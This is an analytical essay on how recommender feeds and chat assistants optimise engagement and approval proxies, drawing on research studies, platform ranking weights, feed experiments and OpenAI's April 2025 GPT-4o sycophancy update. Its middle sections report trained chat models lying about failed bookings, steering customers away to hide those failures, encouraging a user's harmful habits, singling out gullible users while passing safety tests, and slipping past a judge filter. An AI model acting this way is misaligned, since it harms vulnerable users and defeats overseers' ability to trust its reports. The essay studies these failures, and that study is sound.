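In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that designers predict how a recommender will change users' preferences before they release it. The researchers train a model on records of what users saw and chose, use it to infer how preferences change, and then simulate the same users with the new recommender.

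Designers must also decide which changes to worry about. The paper uses two reference points: the tastes users started with, and the tastes they would develop with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. It adds two terms to the objective, so a recommendation scores well only if it suits these reference tastes as well as the user's current taste. This is also a mixed objective, with equal weights on the three terms.

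In a simulation, the recommenders achieved the following engagement, judged by each set of tastes:

| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no added terms | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no added terms | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the added terms, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up watching things they would not have valued at the start. It pushed their tastes towards a region where their choices were easier to predict. The researchers had designed the simulated users with such a region so that a long-term recommender would have an incentive to manipulate them.

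The added terms largely prevented this, but they reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept. The gains in the last two columns are unsurprising, because the recommender trained on exactly those quantities. More encouragingly, training worked almost as well when the recommender practised on the learned model of users, without access to the true rules of the simulation.

The penalty can also apply to changes people would welcome. If a feed introduces someone to astronomy and they come to love it, neither their old tastes nor a random feed would predict that new interest. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar problem with relying on an outdated picture of the user, since someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would still see very little of it.

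### Chat models that learn whom to mislead

A chat model can adapt to a person within a single conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models to win approval from simulated users, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the model's answers from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these conversations, had it hold new ones, and repeated the process.

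There were four kinds of conversation:

- Users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit and approved when it encouraged them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. They gave low ratings if the chatbot admitted this.
- Users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling. If they went ahead they had a good experience, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
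- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views, and liked agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The therapy chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it was clever. Three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

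In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most therapy users reward good advice and only a few reward encouragement of their harmful habits. They called these few "gameable" and described them to the model as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

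A model can raise its score even if only a small minority of users are gameable, because it can treat each user differently. Suppose, with invented ratings, that the 2% of users who are gameable rate encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 3 and good advice 7. Good advice for everyone averages 6.96, and encouragement for everyone averages 3.12. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else good advice averages 7.04, the highest possible score. That is only 0.08 more than good advice for everyone, so a company that watched the average would hardly notice.

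The model learned to target gullible users even when nothing described them as gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the only visible difference was their favourite colour, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. In another test the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out a user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with others, so some people who would have preferred good advice received harmful advice by mistake.

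This kind of targeting is harder when the ratings come from paid annotators, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but can't choose a different trick for each of them.

### What safety data and judges changed

Williams and colleagues then tried to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm by mixing in existing data on safe and helpful answers. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the added data made up 75% of the training data. The model did score better on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so it looked safer while it continued to mislead therapy users.

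One likely reason is that the two parts of the mixture rarely conflict. A model can give safe answers to the questions in the safety data and harmful answers to gullible therapy users, and so score well on both. A larger share of safety data would then make little difference unless it covered the situations where the model misbehaves. The standard tests also miss these situations. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently on the tests than the original model.

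The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. Williams and colleagues gave it several kinds of instructions, including a list of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These methods often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

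In the booking conversations, the judge stopped the assistant from lying about whether a booking had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A customer would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but might never realise that the assistant had a reason to discourage them.

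The judge was good at recognising harm in the therapy and political conversations, but harmful behaviour still developed there. The judge removed the blatant cases, so the model learned from the borderline ones that passed, and its behaviour then became more extreme. This suggests that a judge can fail as a training filter even if it would be useful for inspecting the finished model. The inspection would need to use conversations like those in training, because general tests miss the users whom the model targets.

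The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason privately before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

All of these results came from simulated users, and some of the situations were artificial. For example, no real booking tool fails every time. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as some small group of real people would reward harmful answers. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. That study is evidence that models can learn to deceive real people, but not that they pick out vulnerable ones.

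Later work has included human participants. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. They separately measured how often a model used manipulative methods and whether it changed what people believed or did. The experiments tested whether models can manipulate people, not whether training on approval teaches them to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about detecting chat assistants that target vulnerable people.

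### Losing agency to a system that does what people intend

The booking assistant deceived its users, but people might also lose control of their lives to an AI that was honest with them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that this could happen with an AI that didn't seek power and did only what people intended. They define agency as the capacity to act effectively in the world, which requires people to be able to predict the effects of their actions and to change things. They reason that people's intentions depend partly on outside influences, which would include a powerful AI. An AI that aims to fulfil intentions could therefore succeed by making them narrower and easier to fulfil.

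Suppose somebody enjoys cooking and painting equally, and an assistant suggests whichever they did more often last month. If they cook slightly more in the first month, the assistant suggests cooking, so they cook more in the second. After a few years they may have stopped painting without ever being dissatisfied. Mitelut and colleagues report simulations in which small random biases grew this way. In other simulations, an AI drastically changed people's values even though its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

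Mitelut and colleagues propose making the preservation of agency a separate goal, with its own penalty, and setting hard limits on how far an AI may influence values. Without such a goal, agency would be what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an omitted attribute. But a measure of agency would be another proxy. If it counted the options a person has, for instance, an assistant could raise its score by offering a hundred nearly identical ones. Mitelut and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over more of the work of judging agency, so people would rely on an AI to tell them whether they were becoming too dependent.

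The claim that systems aligned with intent converge on a loss of agency is too strong as a general rule. It holds only if changing people's intentions is easier than fulfilling them. That may be true of a system that talks to someone every day for years, but it is less plausible for one that helps with a single tax return.

### What separates influence from exploitation

Teachers, friends and therapists also change what people want. Suppose the two videos are language lessons. The learner rates the first lesson 2 because it is dull, but gets enough out of it to rate the second one 9. The ratings are the same as for the conspiracy videos, yet most people would be glad of this change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues similarly note that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence in their own examples seem desirable. We therefore can't tell from ratings alone whether the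 influence was desirable.

Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a test for whether a recommender exploits what they call user tampering. They ask whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations did not affect users' later preferences. This test detects influence that serves the system's goal, but a good language teacher, who chooses exercises because they change the student, would also fail it.

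People's approval after they have been influenced is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable, since the influence may have produced the approval. Approval beforehand is better evidence, but requiring it would rule out some good advice that people resist at first. It may help to ask what people want their own preferences to be. One of the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments is a nurse who asks for help because she can't stop buying lottery tickets. A chatbot that weakened her desire to gamble would change her preferences in the way she wanted. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such wishes.

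The method of influence also matters. If the influence would stop working once the person understood it, that is a good sign of exploitation, particularly if the system gains approval and the person loses money, health or time. The booking assistant's remark about the weather works only because the customer doesn't know that the booking failed, whereas a clear explanation of grammar still works if the student knows exactly why the teacher is giving it.

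Openness alone is not enough. The viewer who can't stop watching after midnight may understand why the next video starts automatically. To recognise this as exploitation, designers would need to know that the viewer is losing sleep and wants to stop. Viewing records and ratings don't include either fact.

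## Recommender systems: weighted engagement in practice

Viewing records don't show whether someone wanted to stop watching, so a feed's effect on people depends on which of their actions it counts and how heavily it weights each one. Companies rarely publish those weights. X, formerly Twitter, released much of the code behind its For You feed on 13 August 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), outside researchers had early access and trained and ran the scoring system.

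### One ranking step on X

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to read X's code, traces a single request through the recommender system. The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has responded to before.

A model called Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate post. Most are probabilities that the user will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying to it, copying its link or reporting it. Another is how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. It selects 50 posts to show 35, because later checks may remove some.

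The table applies five of the published weights to two posts. The predictions are invented. Post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is an insulting remark about a politician.

| Prediction | Weight | Post A | Adds to A | Post B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
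| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 10 | 0.040 | 20 | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.208 | | 0.383 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. Replies account for most of the insult's lead, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. The photo would rank higher only if the chance of the user reporting the insult rose above about 1 in 800.

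The weights apply to predictions about one user, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Some people misread the large penalty for reports and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Because reports are rare, their weight must be large to have any effect.

X then adjusts the totals. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It also cuts an author's second post to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%, and penalises posts that are too similar. When two people follow each other, the weight on replies to their original posts rises from 5 to 20. If the photo comes from a mutual follower and the insult from a stranger, the photo scores 0.358 and the insult 0.287, so the photo now ranks above the insult.

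Most of the published terms measure engagement. The closest to a welfare proxy are the penalties for actions that express dislike. Social Media Today gives these as −59 for muting, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for blocking, alongside the −234 for reporting. These penalties can show that a user disliked a post enough to act, but they are much less informative about posts that a user regrets an hour later.

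Twitter's first release of ranking code, in 2023, had a similar form. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, which reads them from the code. OpenTweet, a vendor's blog, lists weights of 75 for a reply that the post's author then answers, −74 for muting, blocking or asking to see less, and −369 for a report. The weight on a reply has since fallen from 27 times that of a like to 10 times. Replies may not matter less now, however, because X has replaced the model that makes the predictions.

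Weights alone also give an incomplete picture of a feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* argues that the training data matters much more than the code, since models learn patterns of behaviour from the data. The 2026 release still leaves out the systems that use Grok, X's chat model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld them so that spammers couldn't use them to avoid detection.

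### Facebook's attempt to reward meaningful interactions

Facebook changed its weights in 2018 and said that people's well-being was one of the reasons. That January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", particularly between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for us, while passively reading or watching may not be. He also expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

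Facebook measured success with a point system, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported from internal documents in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied these points by factors that depended on how the people involved were connected. Before those multipliers, a wedding photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post that started an argument with ten long comments would earn 300.

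Comments were a correlated proxy for meaningful contact. Friends who care about each other comment on each other's posts, but so do strangers having a fight. The change also had a commercial purpose. The Journal's documents showed that the company wanted to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares during 2017. The same term could therefore serve as a welfare proxy in the public announcement and as a measure of commercial health inside the company.

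Facebook's researchers soon concluded that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it now spread further. One Polish party told the company that the new algorithm had led it to move from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones. The pressure on the proxy thus came partly from people outside the company, who could change what they wrote to suit the weights. The company's data scientists also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

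Staff proposed removing an extra boost for posts that were predicted to be reshared through long chains of people. Facebook removed it for civic and health information. According to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change to other subjects if it would materially reduce the proxy, meaningful social interactions. By this point, the proxy had become a target, and Facebook did not allow improvements to the feed to lower it.

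The results were more encouraging when Facebook stopped giving weight to angry reactions. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted an angry-face reaction five times as much as a like. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall, according to an internal document.

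If that finding is right, Facebook spent three years well inside the Pareto frontier, where it could have had better content without losing activity. This is better explained by a simple mistake in the weights than by a forced choice between profit and welfare.

The case is a suggestive but incomplete test of partial alignment. The documents show that an objective with a welfare rationale made some public content angrier and that the company was slow to correct it, but not that users' lives went worse than under the previous ranking. Most of the findings concern the content of posts, and Facebook could have improved private exchanges between friends even as it made politics worse. The company replied that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

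### When people don't want what they click on

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company could harm its users by judging their wishes from their behaviour, even if it sincerely wanted to make them happy and had no interest in advertising. Their model divides a person into an impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2", terms from psychology. System 1 may carry on with whatever is in front of it even when system 2 would rather stop, but the company sees only how long the person stays.

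A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this misleads. A woman opens an app to watch one video from her sister, which is worth 10 to her. After each video, there is some chance that she watches another on impulse. Each extra video is worth −1 to her, because she would rather be doing something else.

| Chance of carrying on after each video | Average videos per visit | Value of the visit to her |
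|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 92% | 12.5 | −1.5 |

Each change that makes the app harder to leave looks like an improvement in the company's data, until one makes visiting worse than not visiting. System 2 then decides to delete the app, and engagement drops to zero. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement also rises steadily until users quit "cold turkey", and some users have long sessions but get very little out of them.

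Another user might watch five videos per visit because every one is worth watching. The company would have identical data for the two users, so no single weight on viewing time could be right for both.

Evidence suggests that the gap between impulse and considered wishes is large. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received an app that let them limit their own future screen time, and others received temporary payments for using their phones less. People who could set limits used them and spent less time on social media. The researchers' model attributes 31% of social media use to self-control problems. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the demand for limits is hard to explain if people's use already matches their wishes.

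*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) proposes a reason why feeds would favour impulse even though nobody designed them to. Impulsive reactions are faster, more frequent and more alike from person to person than considered ones. This makes them easier to predict, so a model trained to predict behaviour accurately will mostly learn about them. The feed then shows people more of what provokes these reactions, and their responses become the next round of training data.

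Lerman argues that these loops can distort outcomes even without personalisation. In the MusicLab experiment, people evaluated songs by unknown artists, and a ranking by past downloads influenced which songs they noticed. A few songs came to dominate, but which ones varied widely between groups with identical conditions. A song's quality, as measured by people who couldn't see the ranking, was a poor guide to its popularity.

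More broadly, Lerman claims that this mechanism helps explain political polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers. The paper presents this claim as a framework and does not test it. Lerman also acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes mental health problems, although studies consistently find that heavier use is correlated with poorer mental health.

### What it costs users to correct the feed

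Many users already scroll past things they enjoy because they don't want more of them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this requires of users. System 2 determines whether the user accepts a recommendation, and system 1 determines how long they stay. The algorithm maximises total engagement and adjusts to what it learns about the user.

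One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose she listens to an average of 12 songs in a row when she accepts a recommendation for the singer, and 4 when she accepts one for calm music. If she always accepts both, the app will keep recommending the singer. To change this, she must accept the singer less than a third of the time. At exactly a third, recommending the singer leads to an average of 12 × 1/3 = 4 songs, the same as calm music.

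Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a session of the singer is worth 2 to her and a calm session is worth 3, and that the app changes its recommendations after five refusals. She loses 10 over the five refusals and then gains 1 per recommendation, so giving in is the better choice for her unless she looks more than 15 recommendations ahead, counting the five she refuses.

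Shirali proves that such a critical horizon exists for each type of user in a model with two kinds of content. Users who look further ahead can steer the algorithm, while the others follow its objective. The horizon can be long, and it depends on other users because the app's first guess about a person comes from everyone else's behaviour. Someone with unusual tastes has to work harder to stand out.

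The app could help by adding a button that takes a little effort to press and does nothing except register disapproval. The listener could then object to the singer without giving up the music. If the effort of each press lowered her payoff by 0.5, five presses would lose her 2.5, which she would recover after three better recommendations. The effort matters because a person who didn't mind the singer would have no reason to make it. These results assume that the algorithm responds perfectly to users' strategies and that each person's aim stays the same within a session. Real listeners may find the button too much trouble, and real algorithms may misinterpret the presses.

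People also try to correct feeds on behalf of others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people saw. The paper proves that when a feed has learned too little about a minority's tastes, a group of majority users can improve the minority's recommendations by engaging with niche content. This also increases the platform's engagement, so users who protest against a ranking in this way can make the ranking look more successful.

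### Comparing engagement feeds with other feeds

An engagement ranking might still serve people better than the alternatives. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement feed with the latest posts from the accounts each person followed. In early 2023, the researchers collected posts from both feeds for about 800 users and asked each user how the posts made them feel and whether they wanted to see similar posts.

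The engagement feed amplified emotional and hostile posts. Of its political posts, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They preferred the political posts in the chronological feed to those the algorithm chose. But across all subjects they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the ranking did at least partly reflect what people wanted.

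Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a more recent study of 715 X users. Researchers surveyed each user about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and rated the posts in their feeds on the same scale. The For You algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The study suggests that people often engage with a post because they disagree with it. It doesn't establish that a feed matching their values would be better for them, since such a feed might just repeat what they already think.

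These two studies describe what people see. Showing that a feed changes people requires an experiment, and the largest experiments found surprisingly little change. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. They switched a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the usual ranking. The study included 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

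People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. The feed had no significant effect on how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics. It was therefore not a clearly healthier baseline.

A related experiment reached a similar result. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users and showed some of them about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. This did not detectably change any of eight planned measures of attitudes, including how extreme users' opinions were and how they felt about the other party.

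These null results may not generalise far. Three months may be too short to undo years of influence, and participants' friends continued to use the normal feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook introduced emergency changes to its ranking around the election. The usual feed in the experiment may have been better than the feed people had at other times. These limitations do not make the null results evidence of harm, however, and experiments of this size should have detected any large, quick effect of engagement ranking on polarisation.

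Two later experiments on X did find effects. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises one with nearly 5,000 users. Turning on the For You algorithm appeared to shift their political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. This might partly explain the difference from the 2020 results, because an experiment that only turns an algorithm off can miss lasting effects the algorithm has already had. X and Facebook also rank posts differently and have different users, so both sets of results may be right.

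*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that changed the ranking of only one kind of content. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic actions. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and up for others.

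Seeing fewer hostile posts made people feel about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare this effect to about three years of change in such feelings in the United States. The effect is small for any individual, and the experiment was too short, at ten days, to show how long it lasts. But the researchers obtained direct evidence, without the platform's cooperation, that the order of posts can affect users' feelings.

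### Comparing a feed with no feed

A ranked feed can be compared with no feed at all, as well as with a chronological one. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family or watching television alone. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also became less polarised about political issues but knew less about the news.

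A much larger study around the 2020 election found smaller benefits. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) compared people who left a platform for six weeks with those who left for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. These average gains are real but small, and some people may gain a lot while others lose.

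Deactivation experiments also can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of everything else on a platform. Somebody who leaves Facebook loses the engagement-weighted ranking, but also the messages, groups and event invitations. The improvement might have been larger if people had lost only the ranking, or it might have come entirely from having an extra hour.

Comparing one person on a platform to the same person off it can also miss the effect of everyone else being on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave TikTok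 together, and $10 for Instagram.

Students used these platforms partly because being the only one absent would be unpleasant. They used them voluntarily and would have demanded money to quit, yet on average they would have preferred that nobody used them. A company could measure each user's engagement, satisfaction or even willingness to pay and find high values throughout. These measures assume that everyone else stays on the platform, so they can't detect this kind of harm.

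The evidence supports a modest average harm from some platforms and a clear gap between what feeds amplify and what people say they want, but not the strongest claims about what ranking has done to society. Vendrov and Nixon conceded in 2021 that the evidence for concrete harms was weak, and later work has only partly changed that. They estimated that unaligned recommenders cause the loss of a million years of healthy life each year. To get this number, they used company figures to put annual viewing time at 100 million years, then guessed that each of those years was 1% worse than it could be.

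### Adding welfare terms and what they cost

Meta's test on Reels, where a survey term raised both ratings and engagement, shows that welfare terms can sometimes be added without reducing engagement. An earlier Facebook experiment had a less favorable result. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and that posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad.

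Facebook trained a model to predict these answers and moved posts down the feed if it predicted bad ones. Users saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company then tested a version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. Visits didn't fall, and Facebook adopted that version. It thus chose a weight on the welfare proxy that didn't reduce engagement, which may have been far below the weight that was best for users.

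Ranking by stated preferences has drawbacks that engagement figures don't measure. Milli and colleagues took the posts they had collected and reordered them by what users said they wanted. The new ranking contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced users' existing views. A survey term corrects for some impulsive clicks, but people can also prefer, on reflection, not to see opposing views.

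Bridging-based ranking addresses that problem by favouring content that people on different sides both approve of. Suppose 80% of left-wing users and 10% of right-wing users approve of one post, while 40% of each group approve of another. The first post has the higher average, at 45%, but a bridging rule that scores each post by its lower approval rate ranks the second higher. X uses a related method for Community Notes, which are user-written corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful.

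Bridging makes it harder for content to rank highly by pleasing one side and enraging the other. It can also bury a true statement that one side rejects, including one that expresses the warranted anger Vendrov and Nixon worry about. It works best where broad agreement is a reasonable sign of quality, as it may be for a factual correction, and less well for a minority's complaint about how the majority treats it.

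A publisher may instead want its recommendations to contain a certain mix of subjects. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple way to do this without retraining the recommender. If 3% of the system's recommendations are opinion pieces and the editors want 6%, the method doubles the probability of every opinion piece, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For each reader, the opinion pieces keep their order relative to one another. The method then mixes the new ranking with the original, using a weight between 0 and 1.

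Kruse and colleagues tested the method on records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. The adjustment made the system slightly better at predicting which articles readers clicked when the target was the mix of articles that editors had made available, but generally worse when the target was an equal share for every category. Putting more weight on the target sometimes moved the results further from it. For equal shares, the average gap between each reader's top ten articles and the target was 4.87 with no adjustment, 3.16 at a weight of 0.3 and 4.03 at 0.99. About half the improvement was lost at the higher weight because the method adjusts probabilities across all articles, while readers see only the top ten.

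These figures come from past clicks, so they don't show how readers would respond to a changed front page. A mix of subjects is also a weak proxy for welfare, because a reader may get a balanced mix of crime, sport and politics and still learn nothing useful.

Any tool that can reduce a harmful kind of content can also increase it. Vendrov and Nixon warn that an objective that lets a company reduce anger would also let it increase anger. Piccardi and colleagues' extension did both in the same experiment. A good measure of users' long-term goals would also be useful to a company that wanted to make its product harder to leave.

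### When the system knows what everyone wants

Better knowledge of people's preferences would remove many of these errors, but not all of them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* includes an "Oracle", a simulated recommender that has exact data on how much each person values every activity and how much they mind travelling. The paper simulates 250 people in a small city for 60 days. Each day they commute to work and then choose something to do, such as visiting a park or eating out. The results below are for the last day.

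| System | Average value of a trip | People worse off than with no recommender | People better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | | |
| Standard | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Filter on expected regret | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Oracle | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The standard recommender ranks places by factors such as popularity, distance and past ratings. It makes people slightly better off on average, but leaves nearly as many worse off as better off. People who choose the option with the highest expected value do worse with it on average, presumably because they were already choosing well.

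The filter removes any suggestion that is likely to be much worse than the person's best option. If nothing is left, the system makes no recommendation, which happens about 45% of the time. The paper says such filters close roughly two-thirds of the gap between the standard system and the Oracle, but the figure calculated from its averages is just over half. Stricter limits on regret lower the average again.

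Even the Oracle leaves more than a quarter of people worse off than they would have been without it. It ranks places separately for each person, without accounting for the traffic its recommendations create. If it sends 50 people to the park they each like best, they may all wait in a queue that none of them would otherwise have faced. It also doesn't account for what each person would have done without a recommendation.

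The people and the city are artificial, so the percentages can't be applied to real travel apps. But the traffic problem doesn't depend on those details. A recommendation that would be right for one person if nobody else followed theirs can become wrong when everyone does. A system that reported only the average value of a trip would show a sevenfold improvement over having no recommender, without showing that some people were stuck in the queue.

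## Chat assistants trained on mixed feedback

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that other people have written, a chat assistant writes its own answers, so training can shape them to please whoever rates them. But ratings are only one part of the objective. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI lists some of the questions behind its reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and whether users like them. The company adds that the signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

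Revenue and time spent are not on that list. But before releasing an update, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. Choosing between versions is a form of optimisation, so engagement can influence the product even if no reward signal includes it. This pressure is much weaker than training, since OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

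### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing one of those updates to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

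The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably added to the problem, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

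Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Such changes can still encourage flattery when combined if the original objective favours frank answers only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer earns 0.3 more reward than a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. The frank answer still leads by 0.18 after any one change and by 0.06 after any two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, so training begins to favour it.

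The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and trial users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec discourages it, but the company's release process did not test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

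*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become fawning. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a rare harm could have affected many people. OpenAI has not estimated how many acted on the model's bad advice.

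### Which part was a failure of weights

The primary signal already discouraged flattery, but the thumbs data was weighted heavily enough to weaken its effect. A smaller weight on the thumbs data might have preserved it.

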